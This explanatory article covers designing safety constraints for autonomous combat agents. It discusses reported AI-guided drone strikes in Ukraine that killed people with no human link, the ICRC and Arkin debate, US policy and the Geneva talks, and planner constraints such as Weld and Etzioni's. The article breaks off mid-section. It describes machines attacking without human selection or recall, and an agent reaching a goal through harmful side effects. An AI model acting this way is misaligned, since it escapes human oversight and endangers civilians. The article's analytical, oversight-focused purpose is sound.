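# Building human-safety constraints into autonomous agents that act on their own initiative in combat

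## What these agents are and whom they must protect

An autonomous agent in combat is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal set by people, choosing many of its actions itself. Most examples in the news are uncrewed aircraft, though the same methods suit ground vehicles and boats. Armies want such machines because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio and can react faster than a person at a screen. The engineering problem is to make them take people's safety into account, including when nobody can reach them to correct a mistake.

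An agent's planner puts together a sequence of actions to reach the agent's goal. If an officer assigns an aircraft to photograph a bridge, the planner works out the route, the height, the order of the pictures and the way home, and revises them when wind or low fuel upsets the plan. An agent acts on its own initiative when it starts an action that no person ordered at that moment, within a mission that a person assigned. For example, the aircraft might leave the bridge to follow an unexpected column of vehicles, an action the officer had no say in.

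### Who selects the target

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapon through a radio link or a cable. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only targets or target groups that a person has selected. Joanna Kakissis watched one at a test site near Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot flew a small drone towards an old car, selected the car on a monitor, saw a red flash that meant the software had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew the last few hundred metres by itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use this model. Discussing safeguards, the head of the test team pointed out that humans select the target. Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site, reports that an interceptor Ukraine has tested in combat against Russian attack drones works similarly. The operator watches the airborne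 targets, picks one and gives the order to engage, and the system does the rest.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department and the Red Cross both use roughly this definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. They point out that it covers decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines. A landmine is triggered by the weight of a foot and cannot plan or hold back, so it is an autonomous weapon but not an agent in any useful sense. An unarmed scouting drone that replans its own search is an agent but not a weapon.

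The scouting drone matters here because these definitions depend on selecting and attacking targets, and much of what determines who dies happens earlier. Ukrainian officials and arms makers are automating separate parts of the process from finding a target to striking it, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. An agent can act on its own initiative in any of these parts.

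### A convoy, a village and a lost radio link

In a hypothetical case, eight trucks carry food, fuel and medical supplies along a valley road to a forward base. Twenty soldiers, one of them a medic, ride in the trucks with four civilian drivers. The road passes half a kilometre from a village of about three hundred people, whose fields lie on both sides of the road. Three uncrewed aircraft guard the convoy.

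| Aircraft | Weapon | Sensors and other equipment | Time left in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Best cameras, including one that senses heat | Long |
| B | Armed | Ordinary camera | Medium |
| C | Armed | Weak camera, loudspeaker for warnings | Short |

A captain at a control post thirty kilometres away supervises all three and has assigned them one mission, which is to protect the convoy until it arrives. Halfway along the valley, the link to the captain fails. The hills may be blocking the signal or an enemy may be jamming it, and the aircraft cannot determine which. They can still exchange short messages with one another. The soldiers in the trucks have no equipment for commanding the aircraft.

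A few minutes later, A's heat camera picks up four people beside a pickup truck, on a track between the village and the road. One of them is carrying something long, which could be a rifle or a farm tool. The aircraft now have three jobs to cover: watching the four people, inspecting a bridge further on, and staying above the trucks. They divide the jobs by negotiation, in which machines exchange offers, bids or claims to decide who does what. Each aircraft reports how well it could do each job and what resources it would use, and each job goes to the aircraft with the best offer.

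Before any weapon fires, the agents have already made several choices that affect people's safety. If they point every camera at the road ahead, they miss the children walking home across a field. Following the pickup at low altitude may frighten the driver into speeding up, and a vehicle speeding towards a convoy looks like an attack. If A's software puts the four people at the top of a list of threats, B receives that label without the picture behind it, and B's own camera cannot tell a rifle from a hoe. The assignment of tasks may do the most damage. If C wins the job of watching the four unidentified people because it is nearest, an armed aircraft with a weak camera stays over them while the unarmed aircraft with the good camera looks at a bridge. This assignment is still efficient by the measure used in the bidding. A check on only the decision to fire would come after all these choices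 and would have to rely on whatever information they had left.

### What "human safety" can mean in a war

A weapon exists to hurt or threaten people, so its designer can't start from the idea that nobody should get hurt, as the designer of a factory robot can. The designer has to define "human safety" before building it into the weapon.

The best-known attempt comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", in which robots must follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. And it must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

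Read literally, the First Law would forbid many lawful missions, because it rules out any shot at an enemy soldier. It would probably ground aircraft A as well, since A's pictures help others to shoot. The law also forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. If gunmen open fire on the trucks and only force can stop them, B breaks the law whether it shoots or holds back, and Asimov's wording gives no way to choose. The ban on inaction also has no clear limit, so an aircraft following it would have reason to leave the convoy to fetch a doctor for a sick child in the village.

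Designers who want a usable constraint have to choose between narrower aims. One is that the agent itself should harm no one. This is easy to write and check, and it may be the right choice for an unarmed aircraft. For B and C, it means the weapons stay locked and the drivers depend on whatever defence the soldiers in the trucks can provide.

Another aim is to harm no one unlawfully. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters and forbids attacks on protected persons: civilians not taking part in the fighting, medical staff, and fighters who are wounded, captured or surrendering. It also allows some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target, if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An agent that fully meets this aim could therefore still kill civilians.

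A designer can also require the agent to keep harm to protected persons as low as possible. Given two lawful ways of stopping a gunman, the agent would then have to choose the one that endangers fewer villagers, even if it is slower or lets the gunman escape. This is closer to existing law than it looks, because the law already requires feasible precautions, but "feasible" leaves more room for military need than "as low as possible" does. Minimizing harm also can't be the agent's only aim, because an aircraft could then do best by never taking off.

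The last two aims have different roles, and one agent can pursue both. Lawfulness can be treated as a safety constraint, a condition on the agent's plans or actions that it may not trade away for mission success. The lowest possible harm is a criterion for ranking the plans that meet this condition.

Neither covers everybody at risk. Apart from the medic, the twenty soldiers in the trucks are lawful targets for the enemy and so are not protected persons, but a guard aircraft that mistakes them for attackers has still failed. Drone pilots in Ukraine have also become prime targets, as Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) for The New York Times. A drone that needs no pilot takes one person out of danger, which is a real safety argument for autonomy, although it applies only to the side that owns the drone. Some of the Russian drones that Kramer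 describes failed to explode and lay largely intact, a danger to whoever found them. A rule about protected persons does not cover enemy fighters who can still fight, and only the aim of harming no one would spare them.

People also move between these groups, sometimes within a minute, and an agent that labels each person only once will misclassify those who do. A gunman who drops the rifle and raises both hands becomes a protected person, and a farmer who picks the rifle up and fires loses that protection for as long as the shooting lasts.

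### Reported uses in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

Both sides in the war in Ukraine widely use semi-autonomous drones. The public evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people there comes mainly from two episodes, and is much stronger for one than the other.

The earlier episode took place in 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. All public accounts of it trace back to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described it to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The story appeared on 10 June 2026. According to the retelling in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten small drones flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode", with no radio link and no video. The Ukrainians later inspected the area with human-piloted drones and concluded that the attack had killed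 "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

If the account is right, the machines searched for, selected and attacked targets after launch with nobody watching. Kokhanovskyy mentions only a geographic limit. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him more fully as saying that everything "in this particular area" would be dead. A person chose the area, presumably believing that only enemy soldiers were inside it, and the safety of anyone else depended on that belief. Kokhanovskyy does not suggest that the drones could recognise a wounded soldier, a surrender or a civilian who had stayed behind. His statement that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that they could not, though a manufacturer's boast is poor evidence of how software works. The drones must have been able to distinguish targets from at least some other objects, such as trees.

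Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator log or video for judging an attack afterwards. Mako also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the drones Kakissis saw. Tom's Hardware reports a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final targeting of humans, which fits Ukrainian practice better, and adds that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to loosen it. The claim about the test is plausible, but it comes from one interested witness, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief.

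The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are beyond doubt. The evidence about the drone is physical, but most of it comes through Ukrainian officials. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer broke the story on 24 August, after speaking to drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team. The Insider's article and the point-by-point account in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) both draw on Kramer's report, so neither independently confirms it.

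The investigators found that drones of this type carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Drones of this type contained commercial Nvidia minicomputers, whose unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Kramer's colleagues photographed the computers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone itself does not appear in the published report.

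People programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, it picked its exact target, most likely a propane tank, using its training on such objects, but it could not get round a building and never arrived. The deaths therefore resulted from a flying error on the way to a place that people had chosen, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented them. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks, and at recruitment centres. No account mentions a safety limit, such as a check for bystanders or a point at which the drone would abandon the attack. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back.

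Kramer also reports that some experts argue weapons should have AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. This is a good argument for a machine that checks for people and can call off a strike. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia does not suggest that this drone could do either.

The drone was not clearly an autonomous weapon, despite the headlines. It fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon if "the propane tanks at this station" counts as a target group that a person selected. Kramer's sources call it fully autonomous because no person picked the tank. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes the difficulty as one of intent, because the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". The definitions don't specify how broad a category can be before choosing it no longer counts as choosing a target.

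Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But in April, CSIS (2026) had already referred to "resulting civilian casualties" from another Russian drone, the V2U, which it judged to be probably fully autonomous. The two statements are consistent if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the drone's role in them to the same standard. Ukrainian analysts found no parts in the V2U that would let an operator control it, and observers have seen V2Us select targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings.

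Ukraine has a comparable weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said in the New York Times interview *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. He said the drone was not in mass production. In August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those strikes.

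The V2U is the most similar of these weapons to the three aircraft over the convoy, because it works in a group. But public accounts of all these weapons describe them as navigating, recognising a type of object and diving at it, with no mention of bidding for tasks or taking account of other people nearby.

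## Choosing the rules the agent must follow and the uses to forbid

A designer who treats lawfulness as a safety constraint has to decide what the constraint requires, starting with the law of targeting, which governs whom and what an armed force may attack. Most of this law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law that binds every state. The drafters wrote the rules for officers and soldiers, who can usually recognize a surrender.

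*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), interprets in detail how the protocol applies to machines. The ICRC promotes the law of war and wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, so the paper is advocacy as well as legal analysis.

Most of these rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. A shot fired by aircraft B to protect the trucks is therefore an attack. Aircraft A cannot attack anyone, but Article 57(1) still applies to it, because that article requires constant care for civilians in all military operations.

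Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because people must make the legal assessment and nobody makes one after activation. On this view, the captain must be satisfied before the convoy leaves that any shot B or C might fire in the valley would be lawful, whoever triggers it and whenever. No one can do that for a machine with an open-ended mission. The designer then has to reduce the number of possible strikes until a person can assess them all in advance.

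### What a machine would have to know

The rule of distinction, in Article 48, limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies because of its nature, and software can learn to recognize one. A hotel qualifies only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge perhaps only when enemy forces are about to cross. To apply the test in these cases, a machine would have to find out who is using the hotel or what the enemy intends.

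The ICRC compares two weapons. One searches for the signature of a type of enemy submarine and is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. The other searches for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, and has a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The pickup in the valley is an ordinary vehicle, so only its use could make it a target.

People are harder to classify than vehicles. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part, but one who steals them for personal gain remains protected from attack. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Article 50(1) requires an attacker in doubt to presume the person is a civilian.

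Article 41 protects fighters who are captured, surrendering or defenceless from wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. No military advantage can outweigh this protection, so a machine doesn't have to weigh one against the other. The difficulty is recognising who is protected. There is no single agreed gesture of surrender. France, Belgium and some other states treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States, Canada and others treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much the same to a sensor. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help, and software that has learned to treat approach as a threat would mistake the crawling soldier for an attacker.

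Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using weapons that can't recognise when someone has surrendered or been wounded may break this rule too, especially when used in swarms, because later machines would strike people whom earlier ones had already disabled. If Kokhanovskyy's boast about the ten drones near Chasiv Yar was accurate, that attack raises this problem.

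The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attacker therefore can't justify civilian deaths with a speculative advantage. Armies already have software for part of the prediction, counting the people nearby and calculating how much walls would protect them. But the prediction must also include foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts off a hospital's electricity.

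The military advantage of an attack depends on events far from the target. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal before the enemy crosses it and not at all afterwards. States also disagree about how much of a campaign to count. Britain, Germany and several others assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this only for a limited operation whose strikes serve a common purpose, such as hitting several radars to break one air-defence system.

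Someone still has to compare the two predictions, and the protocol gives no formula for weighing farmers' lives against fuel trucks. Commanders use numbers mostly to decide who makes the comparison. Michael Moseley, who led the US air campaign in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told reporters afterwards that any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians had needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. Planners proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. A strike below that threshold could still be unlawful if it achieved little.

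Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. A machine may do some of these tasks well. An uncrewed aircraft can fly closer for another look, and software can rank targets by expected harm faster than a staff officer can.

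Applying the word "feasible" still takes judgement, because it means practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC adds that a technical feature such as automatic deactivation doesn't fulfil the duty by itself. If another feasible weapon would let a person intervene or give a warning, the attacker may have to use it. In the valley, the rule could mean leaving the shooting to the soldiers in the trucks if they can defend themselves.

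### Turning the law into orders

Article 57 of the protocol contains both a ranking that software could handle and a judgement that nobody can reduce to a formula, so the articles don't divide neatly into those a machine can follow and those it can't. It is more useful to ask, for each duty, who can settle the question and how early.

Engineers and lawyers can settle some questions before the agent leaves the factory, such as how it should treat a marked hospital. Article 12 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects the hospital, but under Article 13 it can lose that protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy and ignores a warning to stop. Deciding whether this has happened takes evidence and judgement, so a careful designer leaves the exception out and has the agent never attack a hospital. This rule is stricter than the law and rules out a few lawful attacks, but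 it is easy to write and test. The agent could still attack a hospital it doesn't recognise. Hospitals are protected even without a red cross on the roof, so the agent also needs a map of protected sites, which may not include a clinic that opened in a school last week.

The commander has to settle other questions that depend on the mission, including where the weapon may fire, how long it stays active, what types of target it may attack and how many strikes it may make. Each limit narrows what can happen after activation. According to the ICRC, most existing autonomous weapons already operate within narrow limits. They usually attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a person who can intervene watches nearly all of them.

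A geographic limit protects people only to the extent that the commander knows who and what is inside the area. The reported limit near Chasiv Yar was weak for this reason. How long a weapon stays active also matters, because the commander's knowledge can become outdated as people walk into the area, surrender or stop using a truck for military purposes.

Commanders normally express these limits in rules of engagement, their orders on when, where and how soldiers may use force. These orders can be stricter than the law, for example to avoid angering a local population, but they can't permit anything illegal. They typically name enemy forces whose members soldiers may attack on sight. Soldiers may fire on anyone else only because of what that person is doing, which US rules describe as a hostile act or hostile intent.

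Sensors can detect a hostile act, such as gunfire directed at a truck, although they may mistake who fired. Judging hostile intent means predicting what someone will do. A designer can let the agent respond to hostile acts and forbid it to act on hostile intent, but then the enemy can shoot first. Rules of engagement also change during a campaign, sometimes from one day to the next, and an agent that loses its communications link keeps the version it had at take-off.

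Some judgements cannot be reduced to a formula, and the clearest example is whether civilian harm is "excessive". A designer can leave such a judgement to a person and forbid the agent to act without an answer. The designer can also replace it with a stricter rule that software can check, such as holding fire whenever the agent expects any civilian harm. A third option is to train a model on past decisions by military lawyers and let the model decide. That would make the agent more useful, but the model would reproduce the lawyers' blind spots and give confident answers in situations none of them had considered.

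The captain's orders for the convoy could look like this if the aircraft were allowed some use of force without a link:

| Question | Order the aircraft carry | Who settles it | How the order can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The village clinic and school | Never attack them | Designer, using a map of protected sites | The clinic has moved |
| People with raised hands or lying still | Never attack them | Designer | The camera misses the gesture |
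| Area | Fire only at targets in a strip along the road that excludes the village | Captain | Attackers shoot from outside the strip |
| Duration | Lock the weapons when the trucks arrive, or one hour after take-off | Captain | A breakdown delays the convoy |
| Grounds for firing | Respond only to gunfire directed at the trucks | Captain | The enemy shoots first, or the aircraft blames the wrong person |
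| Civilian harm | Hold fire if anyone else is close to the target | Captain, replacing a judgement with a stricter rule | A gunman stands among villagers while drivers die |
| Intentions of an armed person | Never fire on a guess about intentions | A person, if one is available | Nobody is available |

Under these orders, none of the aircraft may fire at the four people by the pickup, because the four have not fired on anyone. The decision no longer depends on whether the long object is a rifle or a hoe. The aircraft can keep watching, and C can use its loudspeaker to warn the people away from the road. The case is hard if the four open fire, because the orders would then let B attack people whom no human has selected.

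### Whether to forbid attacks on people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. This prohibition follows fairly directly from Article 51(4), which already bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker can't limit. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after activation and about complex swarms, whose combined behaviour may surprise their users. These concerns are a good reason to freeze the three aircraft's software before take-off and to test how they divide tasks as a group.

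The other proposed prohibition covers autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known opposing argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He also designed the ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed use of lethal force.

Arkin started with how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by US Army medical researchers, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were roughly twice as likely to have done so.

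Arkin argued that a machine feels no anger or fear and doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, even at the risk of its own destruction, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin also pointed out that people under stress tend to fit new evidence to what they already expect. This may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. A machine working alongside soldiers could also record and report their abuses, and might discourage some of them.

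Arkin claimed only that machines might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. The proposal covered only specialised missions in high-intensity wars with few civilians around, and the machines would work alongside soldiers. Arkin later supported a moratorium until machines could meet that standard.

The survey shows that soldiers fall short, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. A machine's lack of anger won't protect a wounded man if the machine can't detect that he is wounded. Anger is also only one cause of civilian deaths. In Zaporizhzhia, people had deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station. A soldier can refuse an order like that, but a machine will do so only if its owner has built it to.

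The ICRC's legal argument is mostly that autonomous weapons can't reliably recognize who is protected from attack. These weapons strike when their sensor readings match a target profile, a general description of what to attack. A profile of a radar can stay accurate for weeks, but no profile can cover all the ways people show they are protected, and their status can change within seconds. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" where autonomous attacks on people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

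The history of landmines, a crude kind of autonomous weapon, supports this argument. States first tried to restrict how mines were used, through a protocol agreed in 1980 and strengthened in 1996 with requirements for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided this was not enough, and in 1997 they adopted a complete ban on mines that a person sets off, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. But an agent with a camera can distinguish between targets far better than a mine can, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about relying on restrictions than as a prediction of how agents would perform.

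Better sensors wouldn't answer the ethical objection to these weapons. In August 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, jointly called for both prohibitions. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, it would be wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill even if it never made a mistake. Someone on Arkin's side can reply that an artillery shell doesn't recognize its victims as human beings either, and that the victims would probably care more about surviving than about whether a machine chose them. The usual answer is that with a shell, a person at least decided to fire at that place at that moment.

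Arkin's supporters can answer that the legal argument depends on the limits of current machines. If recognition improves enough, the argument gets weaker, which favours a moratorium over a permanent ban. They can add that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who also miss surrenders. The ICRC answers in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, but the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This suggests that armies may use greater precision to strike more often, which would undo much of the benefit for civilians, but it doesn't show that a carefully constrained agent would do worse than a soldier.

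Another weakness of a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons is that such a weapon could still attack a tank and kill the crew inside, including a crew that was about to surrender. The ICRC draws the line there because tanks are easier to identify and civilians rarely drive them. This is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but it doesn't fully meet the ethical objection.

One of the ICRC's supporting arguments has become weaker over time. The ICRC says a ban would reflect present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects, and would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It first published the paper in October 2025, before the Chasiv Yar story appeared. If that story is true, someone had already developed such weapons. The campaign has continued, and on 3 December 2026 *Machines should not make life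 and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, again urged a specific ban.

The two sides are closer on the valley than they appear. The ICRC would bar B from using its weapon against people altogether. It would also restrict autonomous attacks on objects to those that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, which rules out a pickup near a village. Arkin's conditions probably rule out the valley as well, because three hundred people live there and no machine has yet proved reliable enough at recognising them. On either view, B should not attack anyone there without a person's decision, and the row about returning fire should be removed from the captain's orders. The aircraft then can't defend the drivers by force while the link is down. The two sides disagree mainly about places such as an evacuated trench line, where nearly everyone is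 a combatant and the main people to spare are the wounded and the surrendering.

### US policy at the end of 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so much of their regulation comes from national policy. The best-known example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

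The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, including those aimed at people. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except for some systems such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

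Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft can skip the senior review only if, when communications fail, it attacks no targets except those an operator has already selected. In the convoy case, aircraft B would meet this condition if it locked its weapon when the link failed. If B could return fire on its own, it would count as an autonomous weapon, and its makers would need the officials' approval.

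On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision schedule. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected a week later in a letter to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that after such an incident an allied country might restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

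The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and the latest version known to be public is from January 2023.

The definitions are also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. In the convoy case, that could bring the unarmed aircraft A under the same rules as B, because B uses A's label for the four people in its decisions.

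Congress may put parts of the policy into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework would keep the directive's phrase about human judgment, which has never been clearly defined, and list what the phrase requires. People would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them enough information to monitor it, keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and comply with the law of war and rules of engagement.

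The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The committee still favours the weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

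A fail-safe that returns control to a person is of little use when no radio signal can reach that person. To satisfy the intention behind the framework, the designer of B would need a fail-safe that works without a radio link, such as one that locks the weapon automatically.

The framework's status since June is unclear. A committee's draft becomes law only after both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it. The same draft would create a military command for robotics and autonomous systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a similar one in September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November in which the officials setting up the command were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass the legislation they wanted. They aim to have the command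 working by October 2027 and can use the defence secretary's existing powers if necessary, so it may be operating before the safeguards are in place.

### The Geneva talks

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. The group chair's draft text follows the two-part approach that the ICRC supports, which is to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

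The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave supporters a chance to turn this draft into treaty negotiations. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

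The expert group has a mandate to work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

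Russia is right that existing law already applies, and the ICRC agrees that it binds anyone who uses these weapons. But states interpret that law differently, and a treaty could settle questions such as whether a machine may ever select a person as a target. The new mandate doesn't rule out a treaty, but under the consensus rule Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters who want a treaty sooner would have to negotiate it outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which neither Russia nor the United States has joined.

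## Making the agent's planner avoid harm

A designer can make the aircraft follow the captain's orders by letting the planner work freely and blocking bad actions as they come up, or by building the orders into the planner so that it never produces a harmful plan. Research on the second approach began with office software. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described a program that is told to bring a disk below 90% full and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They took Asimov's First Law as a challenge and asked how a planner could rule out such solutions without becoming too slow to use.

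### Two commands for the planner

Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two new commands. The stronger one, dont-disturb(C), names a condition C that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and let Wⱼ be the state after action number j in a plan of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action from 1 to n and every person or thing x that C could apply to:

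*if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wⱼ.*

Whatever was safe at the start must still be safe after each action, including in the middle of the plan.

The weaker command, restore(C), looks only at the final state Wₙ and makes an exception for the goal:

*if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wₙ, or the goal requires C(x) to be false.*

A program that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress the mail again afterwards, for example, unless the user wanted it uncompressed.

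The planner ranks dont-disturb above the goal, and the goal above restore. An agent must refuse an order it can't carry out without breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it may leave a restore constraint unmet if the order requires that. Only dont-disturb is therefore a true safety constraint. In the valley, restore would suit a rule that aircraft C should climb again after flying low to use its loudspeaker, because low flying frightens people. It would be a bad choice for a rule protecting people's lives, because the mission could override the rule and the planner would ignore any danger that had passed by the end of the plan, even if someone had survived it only by luck.

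The planner handles restore in a second pass. It first finds a way to the goal, then adds clean-up actions and drops any clean-up it can't achieve. If there are two ways to the goal, the first pass may pick the one that leaves permanent damage. Weld and Etzioni hadn't met this problem in the cases they studied, and explained that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Fewer actions are reversible in combat, so the problem is more likely to arise there.

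### Four responses to a threatened violation

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint to find the conditions under which the effect would violate the constraint. If there are none, it adds the action. Otherwise it has four possible responses, which Weld and Etzioni called disavow, confront, evade and refuse.

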